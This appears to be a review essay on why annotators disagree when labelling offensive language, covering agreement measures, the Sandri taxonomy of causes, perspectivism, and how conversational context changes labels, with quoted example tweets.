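# Why annotators disagree about offensive language: a taxonomy of causes and what it says about gold labels

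## How offensive-language labels are collected and how disagreement is measured

Offensive-language detection is the automatic sorting of online posts into offensive and not offensive. Detection models learn from posts that people, called annotators, have already labelled, and annotators often disagree. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) collected judgments from five American annotators on a 2020 tweet that reads, slightly reworded so that its writer can't be traced, "Set fire to Fox News (metaphorically)". Three annotators labelled it not offensive and two labelled it offensive.

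By a three-to-two majority vote, the tweet's gold label is "not offensive". The gold label is the single label that counts as correct when researchers train or test a model, and the two dissenting votes usually drop out of the data. The tweet then has the same status as a cheerful "Hello world!" post that all five annotators judged not offensive, although one changed vote would have reversed its label. "I love this shit! #BlackLivesMatter" was labelled offensive by the same margin.

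### What the labels are for and what they mean

Platforms carry far more posts than human moderators can read. *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) describes a common response, which is to train a system to recognise offensive content so that the platform can delete it or set it aside for a person to check. Developers train the model by showing it thousands of labelled posts and adjusting it until its outputs match the labels, then test it on labelled posts it has not seen. Because both steps rely on labels, doubtful labels can distort both the model and the score meant to reveal the model's faults.

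Some researchers have used toxicity scores from Perspective, a service run by Google's Jigsaw unit, instead of collecting labels. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

Research on this topic uses three related terms. Offensive language is text that people judge rude, insulting or hurtful, and Zampieri and colleagues include both plain swearing and insults aimed at someone. In Perspective and related datasets, toxicity means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that risk driving people out of a discussion, according to *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025). Hate speech is narrower than either. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of datasets in African languages, defines it as public speech that expresses hate or encourages violence towards people because of something such as race, religion or gender.

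These boundaries are less clear in the literature than they are here. *Toward Disambiguating the Definitions of Abusive, Offensive, Toxic, and Uncivil Comments* (Pachinger, Hanbury and colleagues, 2023) compared 23 papers and found that they contradict one another on how the terms relate. For example, the organisers of one German competition classed abusive language as a kind of offensive language, while other authors used the two terms as synonyms.

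### From several votes to one label

Dataset builders recruit either experts or crowd-workers, who do small paid tasks online. According to *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025), crowdsourced hate speech datasets usually have about three judgments per post, and a majority vote often decides the label. For their dataset of 14,100 tweets, Zampieri and colleagues collected two judgments per tweet and asked for a third only if the first two differed, which happened about 40% of the time.

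Majority voting is the most common way to settle disagreements between annotators. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets of hateful or offensive text. The builders used a simple majority for 48 of them and brought in additional annotators from outside the original pool for 27. Eight teams held meetings to resolve the differences, and nine discarded the posts on which annotators disagreed. Discarding these posts makes the dataset cleaner, but it also makes the task easier than real moderation.

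Wang and colleagues point out that majority voting assumes that a true answer exists and is worth having, and that agreement among annotators reveals it. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) similarly describes the traditional view, in which each item (one text to be labelled) has one correct label and voting removes disagreement as noise. Voting is sensible if the dissenting annotators have made mistakes. But suppose that 40% of all potential annotators would sincerely call a certain tweet offensive. Three annotators drawn at random will return an offensive majority about 35% of the time, and five will do so about 32% of the time. Adding two more votes hardly helps, because the label still depends on which annotators were drawn.

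Split votes are common. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines the individual votes in HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowd-workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. Of the 15,383 training posts, 48.7% had at least one dissenting vote.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. This share can be high by chance when one label is much more common than the other. Two annotators who each label 95% of tweets harmless at random, without reading them, will agree about 90% of the time.

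Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce, and divides the result by the largest improvement on chance that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators, A and B, label 100 tweets as follows.

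| | B: offensive | B: not offensive | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: offensive | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: not offensive | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| B's total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 20 + 60 of the 100 tweets, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each calls 30% of the tweets offensive. If their choices were independent, both would say "offensive" on 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 of the tweets and both would say "not offensive" on 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, so chance agreement is 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A widely used scale labels values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", but *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) notes that researchers do not all accept such thresholds.

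Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also copes with missing labels and with ordered scales.

All these figures depend on how common the labels are. If the annotators in the example still disagreed on 20 tweets but agreed on only 5 offensive tweets and 75 harmless ones, they would still agree 80% of the time, but kappa would fall to about 0.22. The same happens in real data. For the label "call for violence" in a corpus of posts from the social network Gab, the *Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets* lists a Fleiss' kappa of 0.28, but 0.97 on a version of kappa that adjusts for lopsided labels. A reader who saw only the first number would think the annotators hardly agreed. The survey found both an agreement value and a named measure for only 13 of its 28 datasets.

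A low kappa also does not reveal why annotators disagreed. James lists vague instructions, too little training and the subjectivity of the task as possible reasons for low agreement. The formula cannot separate them because it uses only counts of labels. In the worked example, kappa would be 0.52 whether the 20 disputed tweets were puzzling jokes or clear cases that a tired annotator got wrong.

### The dataset of Leonardelli and colleagues

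To find out why annotators disagree, a researcher has to examine many of the texts they disagreed on. Leonardelli and colleagues built their dataset with this in mind. It contains 10,753 English tweets from 2020 about Covid-19 (3,472), the US presidential election (3,490) and Black Lives Matter (3,791). Each tweet has five votes.

The team began by collecting tweets that contained certain keywords and hashtags, and drew 400,000 of them at random. Most such tweets are plainly harmless, so sending a random selection to annotators would have spent most of the money on easy cases. To find harder ones, the team trained five classifiers, all versions of the language model BERT, on an older collection of abusive tweets. The classifiers differed only in their training mix. For instance, one was trained on the offensive examples twice, and another on the harmless ones twice. Each classifier then classified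 all 400,000 tweets. The classifiers agreed unanimously on about 92% of the tweets, split 4 to 1 on about 5%, and split 3 to 2 on the remaining 3%.

The team then took 1,300 tweets from each of these three groups for each subject, half of them predicted offensive and half not. Crowd-workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, all native English speakers from the United States, labeled the tweets for about $6 an hour on average. The instructions defined offensive language as profane, rude, violent or vulgar words used to insult or debase a person or group, and included sarcasm meant to hurt. They also told workers to set their own opinions aside and judge only the abusive content.

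Workers labelled tweets in batches of five, and each batch contained one hidden test tweet on which three expert linguists had already agreed. A worker who got the test tweet wrong lost the whole batch. Afterwards the team deleted everything from workers whose accuracy on the test tweets was below 70%, and dropped any tweet that no longer had five votes. They wanted the disagreement that remained to owe as little as possible to spam and haste. (How well such filters work is a question for the section on careless labelling.)

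The five votes on a tweet can split in three ways, which Leonardelli and colleagues call agreement levels.

| Agreement level | Votes | Share of the dataset | Estimated share of the 400,000-tweet pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A++ | 5 to 0 | 42.2% | 68.5% |
| A+ | 4 to 1 | 29.3% | 19.1% |
| A0 | 3 to 2 | 28.5% | 12.4% |

The right-hand column is a projection, because people labelled only some of the 400,000 tweets. The team grouped all the tweets by how the classifiers had voted, and assumed that each group would divide annotators in the same proportions as its labelled tweets had.

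The two columns differ because of how the tweets were selected. Tweets that split the classifiers 3 to 2 were 3% of the pool but a third of what went to the annotators. Classifier votes predict human votes only moderately well (the correlation is 0.51), but that is enough for the selection to raise disagreement among annotators. Annotators split 3 to 2 on 8% of the tweets that all five classifiers had called not offensive, and on 34% of those that had split the classifiers 3 to 2. Taking half the tweets from those predicted offensive also raised disagreement, since annotators split 3 to 2 on a third of the tweets that all five classifiers had called offensive.

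Disagreement in other datasets is closer to that in the pool. Leonardelli and colleagues put 1,173 tweets from the test set of a popular 2020 competition through nearly the same procedure, and only 9.6% split 3 to 2. Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *The Effectiveness of LLMs as Annotators*, list the share of unanimous items in three other datasets of abusive or sexist text as 65%, 69% and 86%, against 42% here. The comparison is rough, because the number of annotators per item varies from three to eight and unanimity is harder to reach in a larger group. Still, annotators disagree unusually often on this dataset because its tweets were chosen for difficulty, and the causes of disagreement could well occur in different proportions in an ordinary stream of tweets.

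Disagreement matters outside the dataset despite the 12.4% figure, because close votes are more common in the class that a moderation system is meant to find. The same projection gives only about 11% of the pool an offensive majority label, and roughly 39% of those labels rest on a 3 to 2 vote, compared with about 9% of the "not offensive" labels.

### Four places to look for a cause

Researchers still use the dataset in the traditional way. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) takes the majority of the five votes as ground truth and treats the agreement level as a measure of how ambiguous a tweet's language is. Using agreement to measure ambiguity assumes that ambiguous language causes the disagreement, but that is only one possible cause. *Why Don’t You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023), which tested a taxonomy of causes on these tweets, mentions four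 in its introduction: the annotator, the text, the task and the quality of the labelling.

All four could apply to the Fox News tweet. An annotator who detests the channel might accept a joke that a loyal viewer would find offensive. The text is short, and no surrounding context shows whether the writer was angry or joking. The instructions mentioned insulting an individual or a group but left annotators to decide whether a television channel counts as either. One of the five annotators may also have been hurrying and clicked the wrong button.

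## The view that annotators' own judgement causes most disagreement

Sandri and colleagues took 2,574 tweets with split votes from the Leonardelli dataset and assigned each one a likely reason for the split. They attributed 66% of the splits to Subjectivity, their term for disagreement that comes from annotators' identity, beliefs and background. They attributed about a third to ambiguous or incomplete text, and 0.5% to careless labelling. If these figures are right, most of the dissenting votes that majority voting discards are sincere opinions.

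### How Sandri and colleagues built the taxonomy

The taxonomy began as Sandri's (2022) thesis at the University of Pavia, *Identificazione di linguaggio offensivo*. Sandri looked for linguistic sources of disagreement in English tweets with five votes each, and used the same four categories as the later paper: Sloppy annotation, Ambiguity, Missing information and Subjectivity.

Sandri and colleagues review earlier lists of causes and draw on them for their categories. A 2008 study of metaphor had separated slips of attention from genuine disagreement. Valerio Basile and co-authors (2021) named differences between individuals, features of the text, and context. Alexandra Uma and co-authors (2021) listed annotation errors, vague annotation schemes, ambiguity that depends on context, difficult items and subjectivity. Sandri and colleagues kept the distinction between a text that is ambiguous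 in itself and one that is unclear because context is missing. They then added subtypes as they read examples in existing datasets, and kept refining definitions and adding new ones during the coding.

Two of the four authors already knew the tweets from a 2021 study, in which Leonardelli and colleagues read those that split annotators 3 to 2 and noted what they had in common. Some had pronouns that pointed to an earlier tweet, as in "Should a thrown this clowns bike off the bridge!" Others expressed anger at nobody in particular ("Amen! Enough of this crap!"), and a great many were rhetorical questions. The team concluded that most of the disagreement came from real differences in interpretation. They also suspected that annotators' opinions of Black Lives Matter and the election had influenced some of the labels. Personal bias, the largest subtype in the 2023 results, formalises that suspicion.

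The taxonomy leaves out one cause on Uma's list, a vague annotation scheme. Sandri and colleagues mention poorly written guidelines in their introduction, but their coders had no category for them. If vague instructions caused the split over the Fox News tweet, the coder would still have to attribute it to the text, the annotator or carelessness. The results therefore can't show how often the annotation scheme caused disagreement.

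### The four categories and their subtypes

The taxonomy has 13 subtypes. The examples below come from the paper, and some of them are shortened.

| Category | Subtype | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sloppy annotation | Noise | A plainly wrong label | "In a singular voice, art across the world..", labelled offensive |
| Ambiguity | Analogy | Metaphor, simile and other comparisons | "Trump is a walking petri dish." |
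| Ambiguity | False assertion | The opposite of what the writer thinks, or an absurd exaggeration | "George Floyd cured Covid-19" |
| Ambiguity | Rhetorical question | A question that makes a point and wants no answer | "why do we treat our prisoners like this?" |
| Ambiguity | Sarcasm | Mockery in words that mean the opposite of what they seem to | "Who knew a side effect of COVID would be gross incompetence." |
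| Ambiguity | Word play | Puns, acronyms and alliteration | "#DemocRATS" |
| Ambiguity | Reported speech | Someone else's words, such as a headline | "White Bystanders With Rifles Stare Down George Floyd Protesters" |
| Missing information | Ungrammatical | Typing errors, slang, non-standard varieties and mixed languages | "when dey go into a store" |
| Missing information | No context | Pronouns, links or mentions that point outside the tweet | "Dude this guy is serious?" |
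| Missing information | Not complete | Fragments, such as one tweet from a thread | "Wtaf, a farce in three parts:" |
| Subjectivity | Personal bias | Divisive topics, and words whose force depends on the reader's opinions | "He is another nut case." |
| Subjectivity | Swearing | Swear words that hurt some readers and mean little to others | "2nd wave about to be a bitch" |
| Subjectivity | Threatening | Threats and violent expressions | "U r going to jail." |

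More context would settle some categories of disagreement but not others. An annotator who sees only "a farce in three parts" could probably label it confidently after reading the rest of the thread. Context would not settle a disagreement over "He is another nut case," because everyone already understands that the writer is insulting a man, and annotators who despise him may still find the insult fair.

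The boundaries between some categories are unclear. Sandri and colleagues place sarcasm under Ambiguity, but they explain that readers need context and world knowledge to recognise it because a tweet has no tone of voice. They place non-standard English under Missing information because annotators who don't speak the variety are more likely to misread it. Such a tweet is clear to someone who does speak the variety, so the disagreement depends as much on the annotator as on the text.

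### How the coders assigned a cause

The coding guidelines, in an appendix to the paper, have four steps. The coder first looks for anything in the tweet that could make annotators disagree, picks the main source of disagreement and assigns it to a category. She then chooses a subtype. Next she checks for a second source, which may belong to the same category if its subtype is different. If she finds one, she chooses its subtype.

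Each label has a guiding question. For Noise, the coder asks whether annotators marked a clearly harmless text as offensive, or a clearly offensive one as harmless. For Ambiguity, she asks whether the text has several interpretations, with nothing to show which is correct. A nickname such as "bunker boy" for Donald Trump counts as Analogy, and any acronym or alliteration counts as Word play.

The Missing information category applies when annotators disagree because the text is hard to interpret. Typing errors count only if they make the text incomprehensible, so writing "your" for "you're" never counts. The test for No context is much easier to meet. The coder looks for a link, a mention of another user, a demonstrative such as "this", or a pronoun with nothing to refer to.

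Subjectivity applies when something in the text lets annotators' opinions interfere with their judgement. Personal bias covers words open to subjective reading, such as "racist", "clown", "pathetic" and "liar", and critical opinions on topics like vaccines and masks. Swearing includes "crap" and "bullshit" as well as "moron" and "dumb", but not acronyms such as WTF. Threatening includes phrases such as "shut up" and "get out".

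Many tweets meet more than one test, and the coder has to decide which source is the main one. Two of the paper's examples begin by mentioning another user, which is enough for No context, but the linguist coded only "Freaking love it" that way and coded "You're a bumbling fool" as Personal bias. Both choices are sensible, but they rest on her judgement because the guidelines don't rank the sources. The Fox News tweet would be harder to code, because it refers to setting fire to something, is openly metaphorical, and targets a channel that Americans disagree about. A coder could make a case for Threatening, Analogy or Personal bias.

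The coder needs the annotators' votes only for the Noise label. She can answer the other questions from the tweet alone, and none concerns who the annotators were. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, observe that the taxonomy treats annotators' identity as something to infer from the text. Sandri and colleagues concede that personal bias is hard to identify when the annotators are unknown. They infer it when the topic is divisive, reasoning that opinions are then very likely to affect labels.

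### What the coding found

A trained linguist coded every tweet in the dataset's test portion on which the five annotators had split 3 to 2 or 4 to 1, and some from the training portion. She coded no unanimous tweets. A second linguist independently coded 200 of the tweets, half from each agreement level. Cohen's kappa between the two was 0.591, which Sandri and colleagues describe as moderate. The linguists then resolved their differences by discussion.

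The paper reports 1,756 tweets in the test portion and 809 in the training portion. These add up to 2,565, nine short of the stated total of 2,574. The category counts add up to 2,574, so the error is probably in one of the subset sizes and has little effect on the shares.

| Category | A0 (3 to 2) | A+ (4 to 1) | Total | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 996 (65.6%) | 703 (66.6%) | 1,699 | 66.0% |
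| Ambiguity | 302 (19.9%) | 201 (19.0%) | 503 | 19.5% |
| Missing information | 218 (14.4%) | 142 (13.4%) | 360 | 14.0% |
| Sloppy annotation | 2 (0.1%) | 10 (0.9%) | 12 | 0.5% |
| All | 1,518 | 1,056 | 2,574 | 100% |

The ranking is the same at both agreement levels, and the shares hardly change. Going by the counts for Sloppy annotation, a lone dissenter is careless more often than two dissenters who agree with each other, as one might expect, but the linguist still found a clear mistake in fewer than 1% of the 4 to 1 votes. Sandri and colleagues attribute this low rate to the strict quality control in the original dataset, which had removed many unreliable workers, so their figure shouldn't be applied to datasets with looser checks.

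The paper also breaks down the test portion by subtype. The counts add up to 1,755.

| Subtype | Category | Tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal bias | Subjectivity | 729 | 41.5% |
| Swearing | Subjectivity | 427 | 24.3% |
| No context | Missing information | 183 | 10.4% |
| Sarcasm | Ambiguity | 97 | 5.5% |
| Reported speech | Ambiguity | 82 | 4.7% |
| Analogy | Ambiguity | 62 | 3.5% |
| Rhetorical question | Ambiguity | 60 | 3.4% |
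| Threatening | Subjectivity | 41 | 2.3% |
| Word play | Ambiguity | 33 | 1.9% |
| False assertion | Ambiguity | 20 | 1.1% |
| Ungrammatical | Missing information | 14 | 0.8% |
| Not complete | Missing information | 7 | 0.4% |

Personal bias and Swearing together make up about two thirds of the test portion. Rhetorical questions had seemed very frequent to Leonardelli and colleagues among the 3 to 2 votes, but they are the main cause of disagreement in only 3.4% of the tweets. Both can be true if many of those questions were also about politics or contained a swear word, and the linguist took the politics or the swearing to be the main cause.

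These counts include only the first cause given for each tweet. About 40% of the tweets received more than one cause, and Subjectivity had the most such tweets, usually in combination with Missing information. The 66% is therefore less reliable than it looks. If Subjectivity came first for every tweet with several causes, it would be the sole cause for only about a quarter of the 2,574 tweets. But the 66% must also leave out some tweets for which Subjectivity was the second cause, because the table counts them under Ambiguity or Missing information. The safest conclusion is that the linguist judged opinion to be the leading cause in two thirds of the cases, often alongside another cause.

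Subtracting the test tweets from the published totals leaves about 819 training tweets. Subjectivity accounts for 61% of the training tweets and 68% of the test tweets, while Missing information accounts for 19% and 12%. The difference in Missing information is too large to be chance if the training tweets were a random draw. Either the training tweets were a different mix, or the linguist applied the categories somewhat differently as the definitions changed. Subjectivity is the most common cause by a wide margin in both portions, but the order of Ambiguity and Missing information is less certain, because Missing information is slightly more common than Ambiguity among the training tweets.

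### Why personal bias and swearing lead

Sandri and colleagues explain the frequency of the Swearing category by noting that hateful posts often contain swear words, but people also swear casually among friends, where it can be a sign of closeness. For some readers a swear word has lost its original meaning and only adds emphasis, a process linguists call desemanticisation, while others still find it hurtful. The tweet "2nd wave about to be a bitch" is about a virus and insults nobody, but annotators who object to the word may label it offensive anyway and so disagree with those who no longer notice it.

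The explanation fits that tweet but probably not every tweet under the heading. The list of swear words includes "moron" and "dumb", so some of the 427 tweets presumably contain ordinary insults that keep their usual meaning. Annotators could disagree about those for the same reason they disagree about "clown", which is on the list for Personal bias. The combined share of the two subtypes is therefore easier to interpret than either share alone.

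The explanation for Personal bias is the subject matter of the tweets, which concern the 2020 US election, Black Lives Matter and Covid-19, all topics that bitterly divided Americans. Sandri and colleagues mention a few tweets attacking Donald Trump that annotators labelled not offensive. They suppose that these annotators supported Joe Biden, and that Trump's supporters were equally lenient towards attacks on the other side. This is plausible, but they had no record of the annotators' politics. Testing whether annotators' beliefs predict their labels requires evidence about the annotators themselves, which later studies collected.

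Leonardelli and colleagues told the workers to set their own views aside, so if opinions did affect the labels, asking for neutrality was not enough to prevent it. The dataset covers only divisive subjects, and the share of Personal bias would almost certainly be smaller in a dataset about cookery or football.

### Disagreement as information

If most dissenting votes are sincere opinions, deleting them as errors is hard to justify. This is one of the main arguments for perspectivism, the position that researchers should keep and model differing annotations because more than one may be valid.

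An influential early statement of this view came from outside research on offensive language. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked crowd-workers to identify relations between medical terms in sentences. One sentence linked gadolinium agents to a disease seen in patients with kidney failure. Some workers chose the relation "side effect" and others chose "cause", and both readings were reasonable. Aroyo and Welty called disagreement "not noise but signal", because its pattern revealed which sentences were vague and which relations people couldn't tell apart. In their experience, more detailed guidelines reduced disagreement, but only by forcing annotators into choices they might not believe. Recruiting experts didn't eliminate disagreement, as medical specialists agreed with one another on just 30% of the sentences.

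Their alternative is to keep the whole distribution of votes and calculate scores from it. The clarity of a sentence, for instance, depends on how far one label dominates:

clarity = votes for the most popular label / √(sum of the squared votes for each label)

When all 13 workers chose the same relation for one sentence, its clarity was 13/√(13²) = 1. For the tweets, the formula gives 1 for a 5 to 0 vote, 4/√(16 + 1) = 0.97 for 4 to 1, and 3/√(9 + 4) = 0.83 for 3 to 2. Developers could then give unclear cases less weight when training a model, and deduct fewer points when the model gets them wrong in a test.

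Five votes may be too few to estimate how a population would divide. Aroyo and Welty found that the distribution of answers settled only at about 15 workers per sentence. Their workers chose among more than a dozen relations, so a choice between offensive and not offensive might need fewer workers, but a 3 to 2 vote is still a very rough estimate.

Researchers who keep the votes can still check for unreliable annotators. Aroyo and Welty scored the workers, and labelled someone low quality if they consistently disagreed with the crowd and didn't generally agree with any other worker. They removed the least clear sentences before scoring, so that workers weren't penalised for getting a difficult batch. They report that the measures were more than 90% effective at identifying poor workers. The idea is that people with a minority opinion will agree with at least some other workers, unlike people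 who click at random. The test would work less well for the only member of a minority in a small pool.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, extends the argument to language tasks in general. She proposes replacing the term "disagreement", which suggests that the opposing views can't all be right, with "human label variation", meaning plausible differences in labels. The new term excludes errors, such as slips of attention. Plank accepts that a single correct answer makes sense for questions on which people largely agree, like whether a picture contains a bird, but thinks it often makes no sense for questions like whether a comment is toxic. Her first practical request is that dataset builders publish each annotator's labels, even if only for part of the data, along with whatever background information they can responsibly release. Other researchers can't recover the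 dissenting labels from a dataset that includes only the majority label.

Plank's definition assumes that annotators usually give their best judgement, and she acknowledges that separating errors from genuine variation is an unsolved problem. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about the reasoning behind toxic comments, attempts this case by case. It first marks disagreements caused by a mistake, then those in which the different answers were all correct, and then those that followed from an earlier disagreement about the same comment. It counts only the remaining disagreements as true conflicts. Sandri and colleagues' coders had no such procedure and could recognise a mistake only where the correct label was obvious.

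*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, makes a more political version of the argument: some of the agreement in datasets comes from how crowd-workers are paid. Workers frequently report that clients discourage subjective answers. They can lose their payment for a label that departs from the instructions, so guessing what the client wants is safer than giving an honest opinion. The hidden test tweets in the Leonardelli dataset may have had a similar effect. Honest workers had little to fear from them, but since workers couldn't tell which tweet was the test, cautious ones had reason to give the answer they thought was expected on the whole batch. If many did so, the recorded votes understate how much people disagree.

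The general case for perspectivism doesn't depend on the 66% figure, because votes on ambiguous and divisive tweets both carry information, as Aroyo and Welty's medical sentences show. The figure matters for deciding what to do with that information. When a tweet lacks context, dataset builders can often reduce disagreement by showing annotators the rest of the conversation, without losing anyone's opinion. When annotators understand the tweet and differ over whether it's offensive, a single label can match only some of their judgements. A platform must still decide whether to remove the tweet, and perspectivism alone doesn't settle that. But it does make the choice visible, whereas a majority vote presents it as a fact about the tweet.

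Aroyo and Welty's own account of the causes of disagreement is broader than the one Sandri and colleagues tested. They use the triangle of reference, an old diagram of meaning whose corners are a sign, the person who interprets it and the thing it refers to. In annotation, these become the text, the annotator and the set of possible labels. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) restates the three sources as ambiguous input, annotators' attitudes and an ambiguous task. The Sandri taxonomy covers the text and the annotator well but omits the set of labels.

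### How far the proportions travel

Sandri and colleagues designed the taxonomy for subjective tasks in any language, but applied it only to offensive language in English. They acknowledge this limitation and add that their findings may not generalise because the dataset is small. They also expect the main causes of disagreement to vary with the task. When other researchers classified disagreements about whether one sentence follows from another, the cause was often the imprecise meaning of words.

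*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) has since applied the same taxonomy to different material. Five annotators in each of five countries (Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States) labelled 1,580 posts as hate speech or not, and the researchers took a majority vote within each country. The countries' labels differed on 692 posts. Two of the researchers coded the reasons for disagreement in a random sample of 400. Their initial agreement had a kappa of 0.556, and after discussion they agreed on every case.

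| Leading categories | Sandri and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 66.0% | 37.5% |
| Ambiguity | 19.5% | 44.3% |

The order of the top two categories is reversed. Sarcasm was the most common subtype, followed by Personal bias, Swearing and Not complete. The Not complete subtype was the rarest in the Sandri test portion, but Lee and colleagues used it for posts that require knowledge of another culture, and their annotators saw many such posts.

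The studies differ in ways that could account for much of the gap. Hate speech is a narrower category than offensive language, so annotators are less likely to disagree over a stray swear word. Lee and colleagues also compared national majorities. If Australians are split over a politician in the same proportions as Britons, the majority label will often be the same in both countries, and the disagreement within each country disappears before anyone codes it. The remaining disagreement is between cultures, and misunderstood jokes and unfamiliar references contribute more to it.

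The proportions also varied within Lee and colleagues' sample. Personal bias was more frequent in the posts they gathered from the four countries outside the United States, many of them comments on news videos. Swearing and Word play were more frequent in posts from an older, mostly American dataset that included Twitter and extremist sites. In both halves of the sample, though, the two most common causes were personal bias and sarcasm, which is a property of the text.

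## The view that unclear text and missing context cause it

People who agree about what is offensive can still label a post differently if they understand it differently. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the post "Keep the hell out", which answers the question "What was the title of that 'hell out' movie?" Suppose two annotators see only the answer. Both think it offensive to tell a stranger to go away, and neither minds the word "hell". One imagines a quarrel about immigration and labels the post offensive, while the other imagines a sign on a teenager's bedroom door and labels it harmless. If they had seen the question, both would have labelled the post harmless.

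Annotators who can't see the conversation around a message have to imagine it. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) describes a project that asked annotators to think about the context in which a tweet might appear, and warns that such instructions risk making the task more subjective. The votes don't record what each annotator imagined, so they can't be used to tell whether annotators interpreted the text differently or held different values.

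Sandri and colleagues attributed only about a third of disagreements to the text, but their figure may be too low because their coders also saw the tweets without the conversations. A coder who saw an insult to a politician would naturally choose Personal bias, even if the annotators had disagreed about whether the writer was joking.

### How readers come to different interpretations

A pronoun can point to someone the annotator can't identify. In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (Yu, Blanco and Hong, 2022), annotators who saw only the reply "You're a sick person" labelled it hate. The comment before it told another user to go and watch incest porn, and annotators who saw both took the reply as an objection to abuse.

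Other posts become unclear when a researcher removes them from a thread or a news page. *Detecting Online Hate Speech Using Context Aware Models* (2017) quotes the comment "Just remember no trabjo no cervesa", which ends in misspelled Spanish for "no work, no beer". On its own, it could be a joke about the writer's week. It appeared under a story about work requirements for food stamps, where it implies that Latino immigrants abuse the programme.

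Readers can't hear tone of voice in text, so they may mistake sarcasm for sincerity. *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021) includes the tweet "Those damn victims...they're the worst!" It mocks a university trustee's limited sympathy for victims of sexual abuse, but an annotator who hasn't seen the news about the trustee may take it literally. Lee and colleagues add that annotators' sensitivity to sarcasm may depend on the topic and on their culture.

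Annotators can also mistake reported speech for the writer's own opinion. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), a set of test cases for detection models, includes posts that quote hateful remarks to condemn them, and gives these the gold label "not hateful". An annotator who misses the quotation will choose the opposite label. The same can happen when someone asks what another person meant. One Wikipedia editor worried about how people might interpret a flame above a gay pride emblem, and another replied, "Flaming gays? Or Burn a gay?" Annotators called the reply toxic only when they couldn't see the earlier comment.

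Dialect and slang can lead annotators to miss hate speech or to see abuse where there is none. Hateful communities use innocent-looking code words, which outsiders may miss. *Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media* (2017) tested this by asking people to rate posts containing ten such words without knowing what they meant. The raters agreed most about hate speech in posts from an extremist community, probably because the rest of the text made the words' meaning clear. Friendly slang can look abusive. Menini and colleagues quote "hell yeah bitches hate that shit", a joke between two people who are probably friends. Even people who know the slang may disagree. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, starts from the hypothesis that agreement on posts containing slurs is low even within the communities concerned.

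### What happens to the labels when annotators see the conversation

Researchers have tested the importance of context by collecting labels for posts with and without the surrounding conversation. If missing context causes disagreement, annotators should agree more once they have it. A change in the average label is much weaker evidence, because context can change the label without changing how much annotators agree. *Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech* (Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak, 2022) gives the example of a YouTube comment, "Good time to disinfect the room with a bomb", on a video of the US president meeting members of Congress. Both annotators who saw the comment in its thread called it violent, and both who saw it alone called it acceptable.

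In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) gave 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two separate groups of crowd-workers and collected three judgments per comment from each group. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the thread title and the previous comment. The groups' labels differed on 13 comments (5.2%), of which nine were labelled toxic only with context and four only without it. Some of those differences may have arisen because the groups contained different people. The team then collected labels for 10,000 comments without context and 10,000 other comments with it.

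Menini and colleagues had three crowd-workers label each of 8,018 tweets as abusive or not after reading the earlier tweets in its thread. About three months later, workers from the same pool labelled the same tweets without the earlier ones. Context made the biggest difference to tweets with swear words. The correlation between swearing and an abusive label was 0.77 without context and 0.39 with it. Context also had a larger effect in longer threads, reducing the number of abusive labels by 42% when annotators saw one earlier tweet and by 56% when they saw six or more.

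Xenos and colleagues showed each of 10,000 posts, along with its parent post, to five annotators, and compared the results with older labels from about ten annotators who had not seen the parent posts. The share of annotators calling a post toxic stayed the same for 66.1% of posts, and the majority label stayed the same for 94.7%. The comparison is flawed because a larger panel is more likely to include a dissenter. If one person in ten would call a post toxic, a panel of ten has a 65% chance of including at least one such person, and a panel of five has a 41% chance. The share would therefore have fallen to zero for some posts even if context made no difference.

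The table gives the results of these three studies and of Ljubešić and colleagues. The agreement measures vary, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Labels when annotators saw context | Agreement without context | Agreement with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues (larger dataset) | Toxic comments rose from 0.6% to 1.5% | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Menini and colleagues | Abusive tweets fell from 18% to 10% | none given | 0.71 |
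| Xenos and colleagues | Toxicity fell for 24.3% of posts and rose for 9.6% | none given | 0.84 |
| Ljubešić and colleagues | Unacceptable comments rose from 25.9% to 28.4% | 0.58 | 0.62 |

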